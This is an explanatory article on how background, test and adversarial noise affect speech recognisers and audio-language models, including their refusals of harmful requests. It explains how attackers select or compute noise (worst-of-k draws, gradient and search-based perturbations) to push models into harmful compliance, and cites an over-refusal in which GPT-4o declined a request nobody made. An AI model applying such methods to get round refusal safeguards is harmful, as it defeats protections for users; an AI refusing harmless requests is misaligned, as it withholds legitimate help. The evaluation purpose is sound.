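# Noise injection in speech models: effects on comprehension and refusal

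## Speech models, noise and how their effects are measured

Noise injection is the deliberate addition of noise or other degradation to audio that a speech model will process. Speech models are machine-learning systems that take speech as input. Some transcribe it, and others, such as voice assistants, respond to it. Noise can cause a model to transcribe the wrong words or answer a question that the speaker did not ask. Developers train many of these models to decline harmful requests, but noise may cause a model to grant a request that it declines in a quiet recording, or to decline a harmless one.

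A change of this kind has two possible explanations. The model may have misheard the request and answered or refused something the speaker never said. Or it may have understood the request correctly but become more or less likely to refuse. Telling these apart requires knowing how speech reaches a language model, how noise alters it on the way, and what the usual metrics measure. The source of the noise also matters. It may have been in the room already, an evaluator may have added it at a set level, or an attacker may have selected or computed it because it works.

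### From a spoken request to an answer

Suppose someone says to an assistant, "Tell me which cleaners I should not mix." The microphone turns changes in air pressure into a waveform, which is a list of numbers. At 16,000 samples per second, a common rate for speech models, a three-second request becomes 48,000 numbers. Software then computes a spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment.

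In a cascade, a speech recogniser turns the spectrogram into text, and an ordinary language model then responds to that text. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, OpenAI's widely studied recogniser. Its spectrogram has 80 frequency bands and is computed over 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds. An encoder turns the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors with half the time resolution, so three seconds of speech become 150 vectors. A decoder then writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the vectors and the text so far.

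The decoder is therefore also a language model. Radford and colleagues trained it with earlier transcript text as context, hoping this would help with ambiguous audio. But a decoder that has learned what transcripts usually contain can also add words that are not in the audio. During development, Whisper tended to insert plausible but almost always incorrect speaker names, because so many of its training transcripts included names. The team corrected this by briefly fine-tuning the models on transcripts without names.

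An audio-language model processes speech without first converting it to a written transcript. According to the survey *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025), the typical design has an audio encoder, an adapter that aligns the encoder's output with the language model, and the language model itself. Some models, such as SALMONN, have two encoders, one for speech and one for other sounds. Qwen3.5-Omni, a more recent audio-language model, uses a spectrogram with 128 bands and the same timing as Whisper's, but its encoder shortens the sequence sixteenfold, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026). Each vector covers about 160 milliseconds, so the three-second request reaches the language model as about 19 vectors. The team trained the encoder on 40 million hours of audio paired with text from another of its speech recognisers, so transcripts influenced the model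 during training even though it doesn't use them when processing a request.

Other designs convert sound into discrete tokens from a fixed inventory. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* that discrete tokens risk losing acoustic cues relevant to safety, while continuous vectors keep the nuances of a voice but give an attacker more to manipulate.

Noise enters both systems at the microphone or in an altered audio file. The language model in a cascade receives only the recogniser's transcript, which looks equally tidy whether the room was quiet or loud. If the recogniser wrote the right words, the answer will be the same as for a typed request, apart from the randomness with which language models choose their words. Noise can therefore change a plain cascade's refusals only by changing the words in the transcript. In an audio-language model, noise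 alters the vectors that the language model works from, possibly without changing any word that the model could report. A change in its refusals could therefore come from misheard words or from some other effect of the noise on those vectors.

How much the two designs differ in practice depends on the model. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared audio-language models with cascades built on the same language model, so any difference had to come from the audio path. When sorting news items by topic in clean audio, the audio-language model Ultravox agreed with its cascade with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect). When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, with kappas between 0.54 and 0.85 on tasks that can be done from a transcript alone.

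Billa also looked for text inside the models. Of the tokens read off Ultravox's last layer at the audio positions, 34% appeared in the correct transcript. Erasing the internal directions that predict text reduced accuracy to nearly zero on every task, in both Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. Erasing the same number of random directions reduced Ultravox's accuracy far less on topic sorting (from 82.9% to 78.9%), but by 12 points on commonsense questions. These models seem to build a rough transcript internally. When Billa gave Ultravox's internal text to a second copy of its language model, the copy still sorted news items as Ultravox did, but it hardly agreed with Ultravox on whether film reviews were positive or negative (kappa 0.14). Billa's explanation is that sentiment depends on negations and intensifiers, which are easily lost. None of these tasks involved refusal, and the open models were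 small (8.4 billion parameters or fewer), so the results show what kind of processing is possible more than how today's largest systems work.

### Kinds of degradation

White noise is a steady hiss with equal power at all frequencies. Evaluators usually generate it by drawing each sample from a normal distribution, so it is also called Gaussian noise. It is easy to reproduce but rare in everyday life. Babble is the sound of many people talking at once, as in a cafeteria, and it masks speech with sound that has the same frequencies and rhythms. *Human Speech Perception in Noise* (2024) counts it among the most common real-world noises. A single competing speaker causes a different problem because the words are intelligible, and a recogniser can produce the wrong transcript by transcribing them correctly. Environmental sound covers everything else, such as traffic, rain and barking dogs.

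Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, assembled 114 ways of degrading speech to test recognisers. They added environmental recordings from four public collections to clean speech. For social settings, they preferred real recordings of meetings and dinner parties, from near and distant microphones. They note that the noise in real recordings is uncontrolled and often unknown, so researchers cannot tell from a poor score which degradation caused it.

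Reverberation differs from other noise because the interfering sound is the speech itself, arriving late after reflecting off walls and ceilings. Engineers capture a room's echoes as an impulse response, the sound that a single sharp click leaves behind, and combine it with clean speech using a mathematical operation called convolution. They describe the room by the time its echoes take to fall by 60 decibels. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) reports results for rooms with a median time of 0.52 seconds and provides impulse responses of up to 1.3 seconds. Because echoes prolong sounds, part of a word can remain in a stretch of audio that an experimenter has blanked out.

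Clipping happens when a sound exceeds the largest value the equipment or file can represent, which cuts off the peaks of the waveform and adds harsh distortion. Lossy compression, as in phone calls and MP3 files, discards detail that a listener is unlikely to miss, though a model may use some of it.

Digital silence is a run of samples at or near zero. No real room is that quiet, but recordings contain digital silence because phones and laptops often suppress sound they do not classify as speech. In *Neyshekar* (2026), a collection of Persian sentences that volunteers read aloud on their own devices, the devices had reduced the pauses to digital silence in 67% of clips. Whisper's training included segments without speech, for which it learned to output a special marker instead of words.

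### Signal-to-noise ratio and level

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, where power is the average of the squared sample values:

signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB) = 10 × log₁₀(speech power ÷ noise power)

If speech has a power of 0.01, noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB has a hundredth of that power, 0.0001, because 10 × log₁₀(100) = 20. At 0 dB the two powers are equal, and at −10 dB the noise has a power of 0.1, ten times that of the speech. Amplitude is proportional to the square root of power, so the noise waveform is a tenth as tall as the speech waveform at 20 dB and about 3.2 times as tall at −10 dB. Each 10 dB drop multiplies the noise power by ten, whether it is from 20 to 10 dB or from 0 to −10 dB.

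Noise levels vary widely across published tests. Shah and colleagues added environmental noise at 10 to 40 dB, whereas Billa tested babble from 15 down to 0 dB. A model that performs well at Shah's levels may still fail at Billa's.

The same signal-to-noise ratio can stand for different amounts of noise, depending on whether pauses count as speech. Pauses have almost no power, so including them lowers the average speech power, and the evaluator then adds less noise to reach the chosen ratio. For that reason, *Single-Microphone Speech Enhancement and Separation Using Deep Learning* (2018) leaves out the silence at the beginning and end of each recording. The median *Neyshekar* clip is 30% silence, so averaging over the whole clip gives 70% of the true speech power, an underestimate of about 1.5 dB, which hardly matters. But if a recording of a short command is 90% silence, the error is 10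 dB, and a test labelled 0 dB has a ratio of 10 dB while the person is talking.

The International Telecommunication Union's recommendation *P.56* (2026) gives a standard method for measuring the level of active speech. According to *Measuring Speech Activity*, the method finds the fraction of a recording that is speech and the level of that part alone, counting the short natural gaps in an utterance as speech. Noise can also have pauses. A slamming door is loud for an instant, but averaging over thirty seconds makes it look faint. *The INTERSPEECH 2020 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge* (2020), a contest in removing noise from speech, therefore computes the ratio of speech to noise only where both are active.

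A second unit, dBFS, measures the level of a single signal relative to digital full scale, the largest value a file can hold. Full scale is 0 dBFS, and ordinary recordings are below it. The speech in the example above has a typical amplitude of a tenth of full scale, or −20 dBFS (one common convention adds 3 dB). Noise at −40 dBFS would then give a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, but the same noise would give 0 dB against speech at −40 dBFS. A noise level in dBFS therefore indicates how hard the words are to hear only if the speech level is also known. If a recording contains no speech, the signal-to-noise ratio is meaningless, so the noise level is given in dBFS instead.

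Loud noise can also cause clipping. In the example, an SNR of −10 dB puts the noise at −10 dBFS, and Gaussian noise at that level exceeds full scale about 25 times a second. Unless the evaluator turns the mixture down, the test includes clipping as well as noise. Turning it down makes the speech quieter. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* restores each noisy clip to its original energy, which lowers the speech by 3 dB at an SNR of 0 dB.

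### Word error rate

Researchers score a transcript by its word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The rate can exceed 100% if there are enough insertions. Shah and colleagues subtract the rate on clean speech from the rate on degraded speech to isolate the effect of noise.

Word error rate gives every word the same weight. Suppose a recogniser transcribes "Tell me which cleaners I should not mix" as "Tell me which cleaners I should now mix." One of eight words is wrong, a rate of 12.5%, and a safety question has become a request for dangerous combinations. The transcript "Tell me which cleaners I shouldn't mix" keeps the meaning but scores 25%, because it contains one substitution and one deletion. Radford and colleagues standardise spelling and format before scoring to remove such harmless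 differences. This cut Whisper's error rate by up to half on several datasets, but it cannot correct a substitution such as "now" for "not".

The example also shows how a mishearing can be mistaken for a change in disposition. A language model that receives the faulty transcript may well refuse, which looks like excessive caution to someone who sees only the harmless question and the refusal. The transcript shows that the refusal was a sensible response to the words the model received.

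### Refusals, judge models and rates of success

A language model trained only to continue text has no consistent tendency to refuse requests. Developers add one by training the model on example requests with suitable replies, including refusals, and then usually on comparisons between replies, which make the preferred kind more probable. The resulting tendency can vary with wording and context. Where the examples were written text, it is an open question how well the tendency carries over to spoken requests and to vectors that noise has shifted.

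Since experiments produce thousands of replies, researchers seldom label them all by hand. Some search for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". Others use a judge model, a second language model that reads the request and the reply and labels the reply according to a set of instructions. The choice of labels affects the results. Harmful compliance is a reply that is both unsafe and relevant to a harmful request, and over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. In noise, it is also common for a model to mishear the request and give a harmless reply to something the speaker did not ask. A judge that can only choose between "safe" and "unsafe" will label that reply "safe", even though the model misheard the request. Judges also make mistakes, so careful researchers compare a sample of their labels with human ones.

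Attack success rate, the usual summary figure for attacks, can mean either the share of all attempts that end in harmful compliance or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. If 100 harmful requests are each tried in 50 noisy versions, and 100 of the 5,000 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 2%. The rate per request is 100% if exactly one attempt succeeded for each request, but only 2% if every attempt succeeded for two requests and none did for the others. The number of attempts matters just as much. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker allowed 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

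## Noise as a condition, as a test and as an attack

A hiss that makes a voice assistant misunderstand a request may come from a fan, an evaluator's random-number generator or an attacker's software, and a listener may not be able to tell which. To interpret the failure, researchers need to know whether someone chose the noise based on the model's responses. If nobody did, they can use the failure to help estimate how often the model fails. If someone searched for noise that would cause a failure, the result shows that such noise exists, but it is poor evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

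### Four ways of choosing noise

Natural noise is sound or degradation that was present when the microphone captured the speech and that nobody chose for its effect on the model. Examples include the hum of a refrigerator and the echo of a tiled bathroom.

Test noise is noise that an evaluator adds at a set level, without regard to how the model responds. The evaluator may generate it or take it from a collection of real sounds, as Shah and colleagues did.

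Selected noise also starts as random draws, but someone runs the model on each draw and keeps the ones that produce the desired response. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) call this a "worst-of-k" attack in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They tried k random rotations and shifts of an image and kept the one on which a classifier did worst. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on commercial services that keep their internals secret.

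Computed noise, or an adversarial perturbation, is optimised against a model. The attacker defines a loss, a number that is higher the worse the model responds, and usually computes its gradient, which shows for every audio sample whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Shah and colleagues also included such noise in their benchmark. Their software takes repeated small steps along the gradient to make a transcript as wrong as possible, while keeping the signal-to-noise ratio within a limit. In a second version, they compute one perturbation on a set of practice recordings and add it to other recordings. They consider this more realistic, since an attacker could insert such noise without knowing what the speaker will say.

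All four kinds of noise change the audio. In *Analyzing Robustness of End-to-End Neural Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Rajendran and Zou (2022) instead injected noise between the layers of a recogniser to study its internals. This noise cannot be played as sound.

### Average loss and worst loss

Let x be the recording of a request, n the noise, and L(x + n) the loss when the model hears both. The loss could be the word error rate. In a study of refusals it could be 1 if the reply is harmful compliance and 0 otherwise. Experiments with noise estimate one of these quantities:

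average loss = E[L(x + n)], the expected loss when n is a random draw from some distribution of noise

worst loss over N draws = the largest of L(x + n₁), L(x + n₂), …, L(x + n_N)

worst loss within a size limit = the largest L(x + δ) for any perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

Here ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared sample values. For a given recording, a limit on ‖δ‖ is therefore equivalent to a minimum signal-to-noise ratio.

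Testing a model with noise estimates its average performance under noise. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines this average for image classifiers, weighting each kind of corruption by roughly how often it occurs in the world. The average is less meaningful when the weights are unrealistic. For example, a plain average over the noise levels in Shah's benchmark would treat 10 dB and 40 dB as equally common, which they may not be for people using a voice assistant.

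Selected noise gives the worst loss over N draws. The expected value of this loss equals the average loss when N is one, and it cannot fall as N grows. Computed noise is meant to produce the worst loss within the limit, which is at least as large as the worst of N draws under the same limit. Other measures fall between the average and the worst loss. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) require a model to withstand most perturbations but not all, because they find that training against the worst case can be overly conservative.

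An evaluator can estimate a model's average performance under noise as precisely as needed by drawing more noise samples. The worst case is harder to measure because finding it exactly requires solving an NP-hard problem (one with no known efficient method) for every test input, as Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Researchers instead search for noise that makes the model fail and report the worst result they find. Any failure they find proves that the model is vulnerable, but a weak search may miss failures that exist.

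### Why computed noise can be much quieter

Noise designed by an attacker can move a model's score much further than random noise of the same power. For example, a simple model might multiply each audio sample by a fixed weight of +1 or −1, add up the results and refuse the request if the total is above zero. If noise randomly moves each of the 16,000 samples in a one-second recording up or down by 0.001, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by 0.001 × √16,000, or about 0.13. An attacker who knows the weights can choose each direction so that all the changes push the total the same way, moving it by 0.001 × 16,000, or 16, which is about 126 times as far.

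For any set of weights w and any number of samples d, a perturbation of length r moves the score by r‖w‖ if it is aligned with the weights and typically by r‖w‖ ÷ √d if its direction is random, so the ratio is √d. For one second of audio at 16,000 samples per second, the ratio is 126, or 42 dB (20 × log₁₀(126)). In this linear model, noise computed to align with the weights has about the same effect at a signal-to-noise ratio of 42 dB as random noise that is as powerful as the speech. Choosing the best of 10,000 random draws closes little of this gap, because it moves the score only about four times as far as a typical draw.

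Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version for linear classifiers. They also studied an attacker who can change only m of the d dimensions, picked at random. This attacker needs a perturbation √(d/m) times as large as an unrestricted attacker does. If m is 1% of d, this factor is only 10. In one second of audio with 16,000 dimensions, the attacker would control just 160 of them and need a perturbation 20 dB larger.

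In one demonstration, an image perturbation consisted entirely of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. The words were invisible but still changed the classifier's label. By analogy, an attacker limited to mixing ordinary sounds in carefully chosen proportions might keep much of their advantage.

### How real models depart from the linear case

A classifier's decision boundary separates inputs that receive different labels. The boundary is flat in a linear classifier but can curve in a neural network. Random noise has to move an input much further than computed noise does to reach the boundary, so the curvature can matter more. Fawzi and colleagues proved that the √(d/m) rule still holds if the curvature is small enough. They then tested four image networks, with m between a quarter and a hundredth of d, and the average gap was within 10% of the prediction.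 These tests did not include completely random noise, but *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the √d scaling for that case and reports that deep image classifiers follow it.

Ford and colleagues approached the question from the other end, by asking what a model's error rate in random noise implies about the nearest error. In a linear model,

distance to the nearest error = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

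where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to each number in the input, μ is the error rate in that noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations (−2.33 for 1%). Their example is an image made of 3,072 numbers, with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. The noise typically has a length of 5.54, but the nearest error is only 0.23 away. Applied to one second of audio, the formula puts the nearest error 54 times closer than the typical noise, or 35 dB quieter. A model that fails in one of every hundred loud hisses would also fail in some very faint ones.

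Most of the test images that Ford and colleagues examined were close to this prediction, but some were far from it. A network classified 0.1% of the noisy versions of one panda picture as a miniature poodle, and from that rate the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. A search found a poodle error at 0.189 and an error with a different label at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. For a network trained on adversarial examples, the nearest errors were further away than its performance in noise implied.

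Ford and colleagues also use a theorem about Gaussian noise that applies to any model that always gives the same reply to the same audio. If a share μ of the noisy versions of a recording, below one half, fall inside some set of inputs, then at least half of all the noisy versions are within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of that set. The set could be the inputs that get a harmful answer. If 1% of the noisy versions of a harmful one-second request get such an answer, at least half of the noisy versions need a change of 2.33σ or less to get one, although the noise itself has a length of about 126σ. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an attacker can find these changes.

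Speech models differ from the linear case in ways that image classifiers don't, and two of these differences make random noise more harmful than the √d argument suggests. First, a spectrogram measures energy, and random noise adds energy to every frequency band on average, so its effects do not simply cancel. Second, loud noise hides the words, and no model can recover information that is no longer there. Real noise also isn't spread evenly over all d dimensions. Babble, for instance, is concentrated at the frequencies of speech, where it is more likely to affect the words.

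Trial and error sometimes works better than gradients for attacking a model. Engstrom and colleagues let the attacker only rotate and shift an image, which left three numbers to choose. A gradient method got stuck on the many small peaks in the loss. Trying all 775 combinations on a grid worked much better, reducing one standard classifier's accuracy from 93% to 3%. Computed noise has an advantage because the attacker can adjust thousands of samples, so an attacker who controls only a few settings, such as speed and volume, may do better by trial and error.

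### What adding noise to clean speech leaves out

Evaluators usually estimate how a model performs in natural noise by mixing a noise recording (test noise) with speech recorded in a quiet room. The mixture differs from real speech in noise because people speak differently when they can't hear themselves well. This is called the Lombard effect, after Étienne Lombard, who described it in 1911.

Louder speech alone can offset much of the added noise. According to a summary of human research in *Vocal plasticity in harbour seal pups*, speakers begin to raise their voices when background noise reaches about 43 dB(A), a unit of loudness weighted for human hearing. Above that level, they add 0.65 dB for each further decibel of noise. If the noise then grows by 30 dB, the voice grows by 19.5 dB, and the signal-to-noise ratio falls by only 10.5 dB. An evaluator who raised the noise by the same 30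 dB but left a recording made in quiet at its original level would overstate the fall by 19.5 dB.

A realistic signal-to-noise ratio matches the loudness of speech in noise but not the other changes in a speaker's voice. *Neural dynamics and acoustic adaptations during the Lombard effect* describes an experiment in which 21 people produced syllables in quiet, in 80 dB noise and again in quiet. In the noise their voices became louder and changed in quality, and both effects had disappeared after five minutes of rest. The review *Noise-induced differences in the complexity of spoken language* reports that speakers also change their formants (the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another) and lengthen their vowels, and that the lengthening is greater in babble than in white noise. It also reports larger changes when people talk to a partner than when they speak alone. It isn't obvious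 which of these two situations is closer to talking to a voice assistant.

*Design and Development of a Spanish Hearing Test for Speech in Noise* reports that these changes make speech easier to understand, even at the same signal-to-noise ratio. They can also help speech recognisers. *Synthesizing the Lombard Effect* (2026) tested synthetic speech at several degrees of articulation and vocal effort, mixed with restaurant babble, overlapping speech and white noise at 10, 5 and 1 dB. It rescaled the noise for each version so that louder speech did not get a better ratio. Clearer articulation still lowered the word error rate in every type of noise, and combining it with greater vocal effort helped most in the heaviest noise.

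People raise their voices in noise, which is known as the Lombard effect, so adding noise to clean speech may make a recogniser look worse than it would be with a real speaker in the same noise. It can also make a recogniser look better, if the training data contained mostly calm voices and few raised ones. *Investigating the Lombard Effect Influence on End-to-End Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2019) found that properly modelling Lombard speech always helped. *Deep Speech* (2014) describes an early neural recogniser whose training data included speech recorded while the speakers heard loud noise through headphones. This altered their voices without putting the noise in the recording.

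According to the Spanish hearing-test paper, the Lombard effect is strongest on words that carry much of the meaning and weaker on function words. Linguists often count "not" as a function word, so it may be among the words that speakers emphasise least, even when it separates a safety question from a dangerous one.

Mixing a close-up recording of a voice with a recording of a busy street also leaves out room echoes. In a real kitchen, the walls reflect both the voice and the noise, and a distant microphone picks up more of the reflections. Shah and colleagues simulate room echoes, but separately from environmental noise. Only their recordings of real gatherings contain raised voices, echoes and noise together.

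### Borderline cases

Café babble can be natural or test noise. If someone orders coffee and the microphone picks up the people at the next table, the babble is natural noise, even if a researcher later puts the recording in a benchmark. If the researcher records the café separately and adds the babble to studio speech at 10 dB, it is test noise. The two files may sound alike, but only the speaker in the first heard the babble and adjusted to it.

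Suppose someone plays the café recording near an assistant, hoping to make the assistant fail. The noise is no longer natural, because a person chose it for its effect. But if that person never tried it on the model, it is as likely to cause a failure as if an evaluator had picked it, so results from test noise give the right estimate. Hostile intent affects who is to blame, but it doesn't make the noise more effective. If the person first tried twenty recordings on the model and kept the one that worked best, the noise is selected.

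Noise also counts as selected when an evaluator, even a careful one, draws three random noise samples and reports only the worst result, because the worst of three is more likely to cause a failure than a single draw. Reporting the average over all three would keep them as test noise. Selection can also happen before an evaluation begins. If a benchmark's makers discard every noisy recording that existing models handle well, the benchmark will overstate how often those models fail in noise.

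Some searches produce noise that is hard to classify as selected or computed. An attacker without access to gradients can make random changes to the best noise found so far, keep any improvement and repeat. Although the changes are random, each starts from noise chosen using the model's earlier responses, so the search is a form of optimisation and the noise is computed. A worst-of-k attack instead selects from k draws that are all independent of the model's responses.

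In *Who Can Withstand Chat-Audio Attacks?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) use test noise, although they describe their 1,680 altered recordings as universal adversarial attacks. For the "explicit noise attack" they added sounds such as bird calls, car horns and crowd chatter to synthetic speech, adjusting the volume so that the voice remained clear. For the "implicit noise attack" they added a tone at 15 Hz or 22 kHz, outside the range of human hearing. They did not choose these sounds based on how a model responded, so the results estimate average effects. A model that does well on this benchmark could still be easy to attack with computed noise.

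Noise had large effects even when it left the voice clear to people. GPT-4o, one of six models in the study, was also the judge and rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply addressed the speaker's words. Its own replies scored 4.45 without noise, 3.37 with human noise and 2.57 with natural sounds such as wind and birds. Five students who rated replies independently gave GPT-4o 4.33 without noise and 3.27 across the explicit noises. Mishearing may not explain the whole drop. The judge also scored grammar and flow, and GPT-4o received 3.41 with natural sounds but 4.78 with industrial noise. A model that mishears a sentence normally still replies in good English, so some of the low scores may reflect missing replies or problems with the scoring.

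The inaudible tones also need caution, because a file with 16,000 samples per second cannot represent a 22 kHz tone. If software generates one at that rate, the samples are the same as those of a 6 kHz tone, which people can hear. Whether this condition tests inaudible sound depends on the files' sampling rate and on how each model converts them.

Yang and colleagues left out sensitive topics, so their scores do not measure how noise affects the refusal of harmful requests. One of their sample replies is still a refusal. When the 22 kHz tone was added to the spoken sentence "It just doesn't matter how I feel", GPT-4o apologised and said that it could not help identify speakers from a voice sample. This counts as an over-refusal, although the speaker had not asked GPT-4o to identify anyone.

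## How noise changes transcripts

Noise can make a speech recogniser write wrong words, leave words out, or hallucinate fluent text that has no basis in the audio. Misheard words become more common as the noise gets louder and more like speech. Hallucinated text often comes from stretches where nobody is talking. Both kinds of error can mislead a language model that works from the transcript.

### Speech Robust Bench

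Shah and colleagues tested more than 20 English recognisers and several Spanish ones on Speech Robust Bench, their collection of 114 degradations. Their averages may include noise as powerful as the speech, because an appendix table lists signal-to-noise ratios down to 0 dB, while the main text gives a minimum of 10 dB.

A plain average over 114 degradations would depend mostly on the most destructive ones. Shah and colleagues therefore divide each rise in word error rate by the degradation's effect on sound quality. They estimate quality with two programs that predict human ratings, DNSMOS and PESQ, and rescale the results to average 50. Gaussian noise at its strongest setting scores 100.9 and a slight treble boost scores 11.6, so the same rise in errors counts almost nine times as much with the treble boost.

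PESQ, a measure of sound quality, is an imperfect measure of how hard speech is to understand. It rates speech slowed by an eighth (81.3) almost as badly as speech with the strongest Gaussian noise (86.1), although slow speech is easy to follow. PESQ compares each recording with its clean original, and a slowed recording no longer lines up with that original, which may explain the poor rating.

On this adjusted scale, where lower is better, Whisper large-v2 had the best average (13.0), followed by Nvidia's largest Parakeet model (15.0). The older wav2vec 2.0 large scored 42.4. Canary, another Nvidia model, led a public leaderboard of recognisers at the time but came fifth here (17.5), partly because it made many errors on speech with echoes or altered speed or pitch.

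Environmental noise did little harm to the best models (2.8 for Whisper medium). Real meetings and dinner parties were much harder, and Whisper large-v2 scored 40.9 with distant microphones. Noise may not be the main reason, because the model still scored 34.9 with microphones worn by the speakers, which pick up their voices clearly. Shah and colleagues measured the rise from audiobooks, and people at a dinner party talk more casually than narrators and interrupt each other.

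Larger models were more robust in the Whisper, Parakeet and wav2vec 2.0 families, but not in HuBERT. The amount of training data seemed to matter little. Models that transcribed clean speech better also tended to do better on degraded speech.

Architecture seemed to matter too. Transducers were more robust than models trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), though the models' age and training may explain much of the difference. Transducers take earlier words into account while moving steadily through the audio, whereas CTC models label each stretch of audio without modelling how the labels depend on each other. Many of the CTC models were older wav2vec 2.0 models, and the gap was small between the 1.1-billion-parameter transducer and CTC versions of Parakeet (15.0 and 15.9).

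The ranking reversed when Shah and colleagues optimised a noise perturbation for each recording. The word error rate rose by 69.1 points for the Parakeet transducer but only 31.1 points for wav2vec 2.0 large. Good performance in test noise therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a recogniser will withstand an attack.

Some groups of speakers fared worse than others. Whisper large-v2 scored 3.1 in environmental noise for English but 12.3 for Spanish, and Canary's word error rate rose by 205 points on accented Spanish. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), however, describes a recogniser for more than 1,600 languages and reports that it was no more sensitive to noise in languages with few resources than in others. Its developers estimated the noise already present in recordings rather than adding any.

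On average, the models made more errors on women's voices in English and Spanish audiobooks, but more on men's voices in TED talks, meetings and the crowdsourced Common Voice recordings. The TED test has only 16 speakers and the English audiobook test has 40, so a few unusual voices could produce such differences.

### Newer recognisers and different noises

Recent recognisers that perform almost equally well on clean speech perform very differently in noise. *FFASR* (2026) tests recognisers on distant speech in simulated rooms. For speech close to the microphone, the mean word error rate was 4.4%, and every system was between 3.8% and 5.4%. For speech from further away, the mean was 10.1% at high signal-to-noise ratios, 20.5% at medium ones and 41.3% at low ones. At low ratios, the systems' error rates differed by about 30 percentage points.

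The type of noise can matter more than its level. *Oído* (2026), which describes a recogniser for a five-dollar chip, compares several small models on 300 utterances. At 5 dB, one model had a word error rate of 2.7% in car noise, 7.2% in a cafeteria and 25.9% in the babble of four talkers. Car noise is mostly a low rumble, which leaves much of the speech audible.

These differences grow as the noise gets louder. *Noise-Aware Lombard Speech Synthesis via Flow-GRPO for Intelligibility Optimization* (2026) reports that the recogniser SenseVoice-Small had a word error rate between 6% and 8% at 5 dB in white noise, pink noise, babble and factory noise. At −3 dB, the rate was 23% in white noise, 40% in babble and 43% in factory noise. Lombard speech reduced the error in factory noise to as little as 32%. White noise is therefore a lenient test, especially at moderate levels. *Towards Quantifying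 Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* found that Gaussian noise at 10 dB hardly changed overall word error rates.

Training on degraded speech reduces transcription errors in noisy audio. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) fine-tuned Whisper models on Javanese and Sundanese, two Indonesian languages, and tested them with types of noise absent from the training data. At low signal-to-noise ratios, adding noise or masking parts of the spectrogram during training cut Whisper medium's word error rate from 225% to 112% in Javanese and from 199% to 56% in Sundanese.

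Error rates above 100% show that a recogniser is inserting many words. In *FFASR*, the two smallest Whisper models reached 117% and 137% at low signal-to-noise ratios. Audio-language models can do the same. In one scene of *RSA-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-Omni's error rate rose from 1.7% without added noise to 557% with four sources of noise. These figures alone don't show whether the models invented sentences or repeated one phrase many times.

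### Comparison with human listeners

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI compared Whisper, their own model, with five transcription services on 25 recordings. The four services that used only people were a fraction of a percentage point more accurate than Whisper, but the comparison did not control the noise. *Too Good to Be True* (De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) tested people and recognisers on the same noisy files, with signal-to-noise ratios between −2.5 and 10 dB. The 20 listeners got 85.6% of the words right, after subtracting any they had added. Parakeet got 95.0% and Whisper large-v3 Turbo 94.1%, but wav2vec 2.0 got only 70.2%.

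The listeners could replay the audio, but they had to transcribe several loosely connected sentences at a time. Even without noise, they got only 95.1%, while Parakeet got 97.0%. Parakeet's lead grew from about two points without noise to about nine with it, so typing errors and memory lapses don't explain most of the gap in noise.

De Oliveira and colleagues also tried five noise-removal programs. All five worsened the transcripts by people, Parakeet and Whisper, although they helped the older recognisers. The newer recognisers had probably trained on plenty of noisy speech but little speech with the distortions that noise removal leaves.

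Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, compared native speakers of British English with Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Outperforms Humans in Understanding Speech*, Whisper did better than the listeners in most conditions, but not in the noise of a crowded pub.

People and recognisers also make different mistakes. UZH News, the University of Zurich's news service, reports that Patman and Chodroff's listeners tended to write fragments when they missed something, while Whisper was more likely to fill the gap with completely wrong information. With Arabic speech at 10 to −10 dB, *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* found that sighted listeners with normal hearing left out 19% of the words and inserted 6%, while Whisper left out 7% and inserted 19%. *Automatic recognition of second language speech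 in noise* found that Whisper was at least as accurate as people on second-language speech, but that its responses differed substantially from theirs, especially in louder noise. Whisper's complete sentences lack the gaps that, in a person's transcript, would warn a language model that something is missing.

### How a decoder produces text without speech

Whisper's decoder is autoregressive, meaning that each token depends partly on the ones before it. The probability of a transcript is therefore a product:

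P(transcript | audio) = P(token 1 | audio) × P(token 2 | token 1, audio) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2, audio) × …

Clear speech makes one next token much more likely than the others. When the audio contains no words, the next token depends mainly on what transcripts usually contain. The decoder could still stop or output the no-speech marker, but if "thanks" is slightly more likely, it outputs that. "For" is then a likely next word, followed by "watching". In the same way, each repetition of a phrase can make another repetition more likely, producing a loop.

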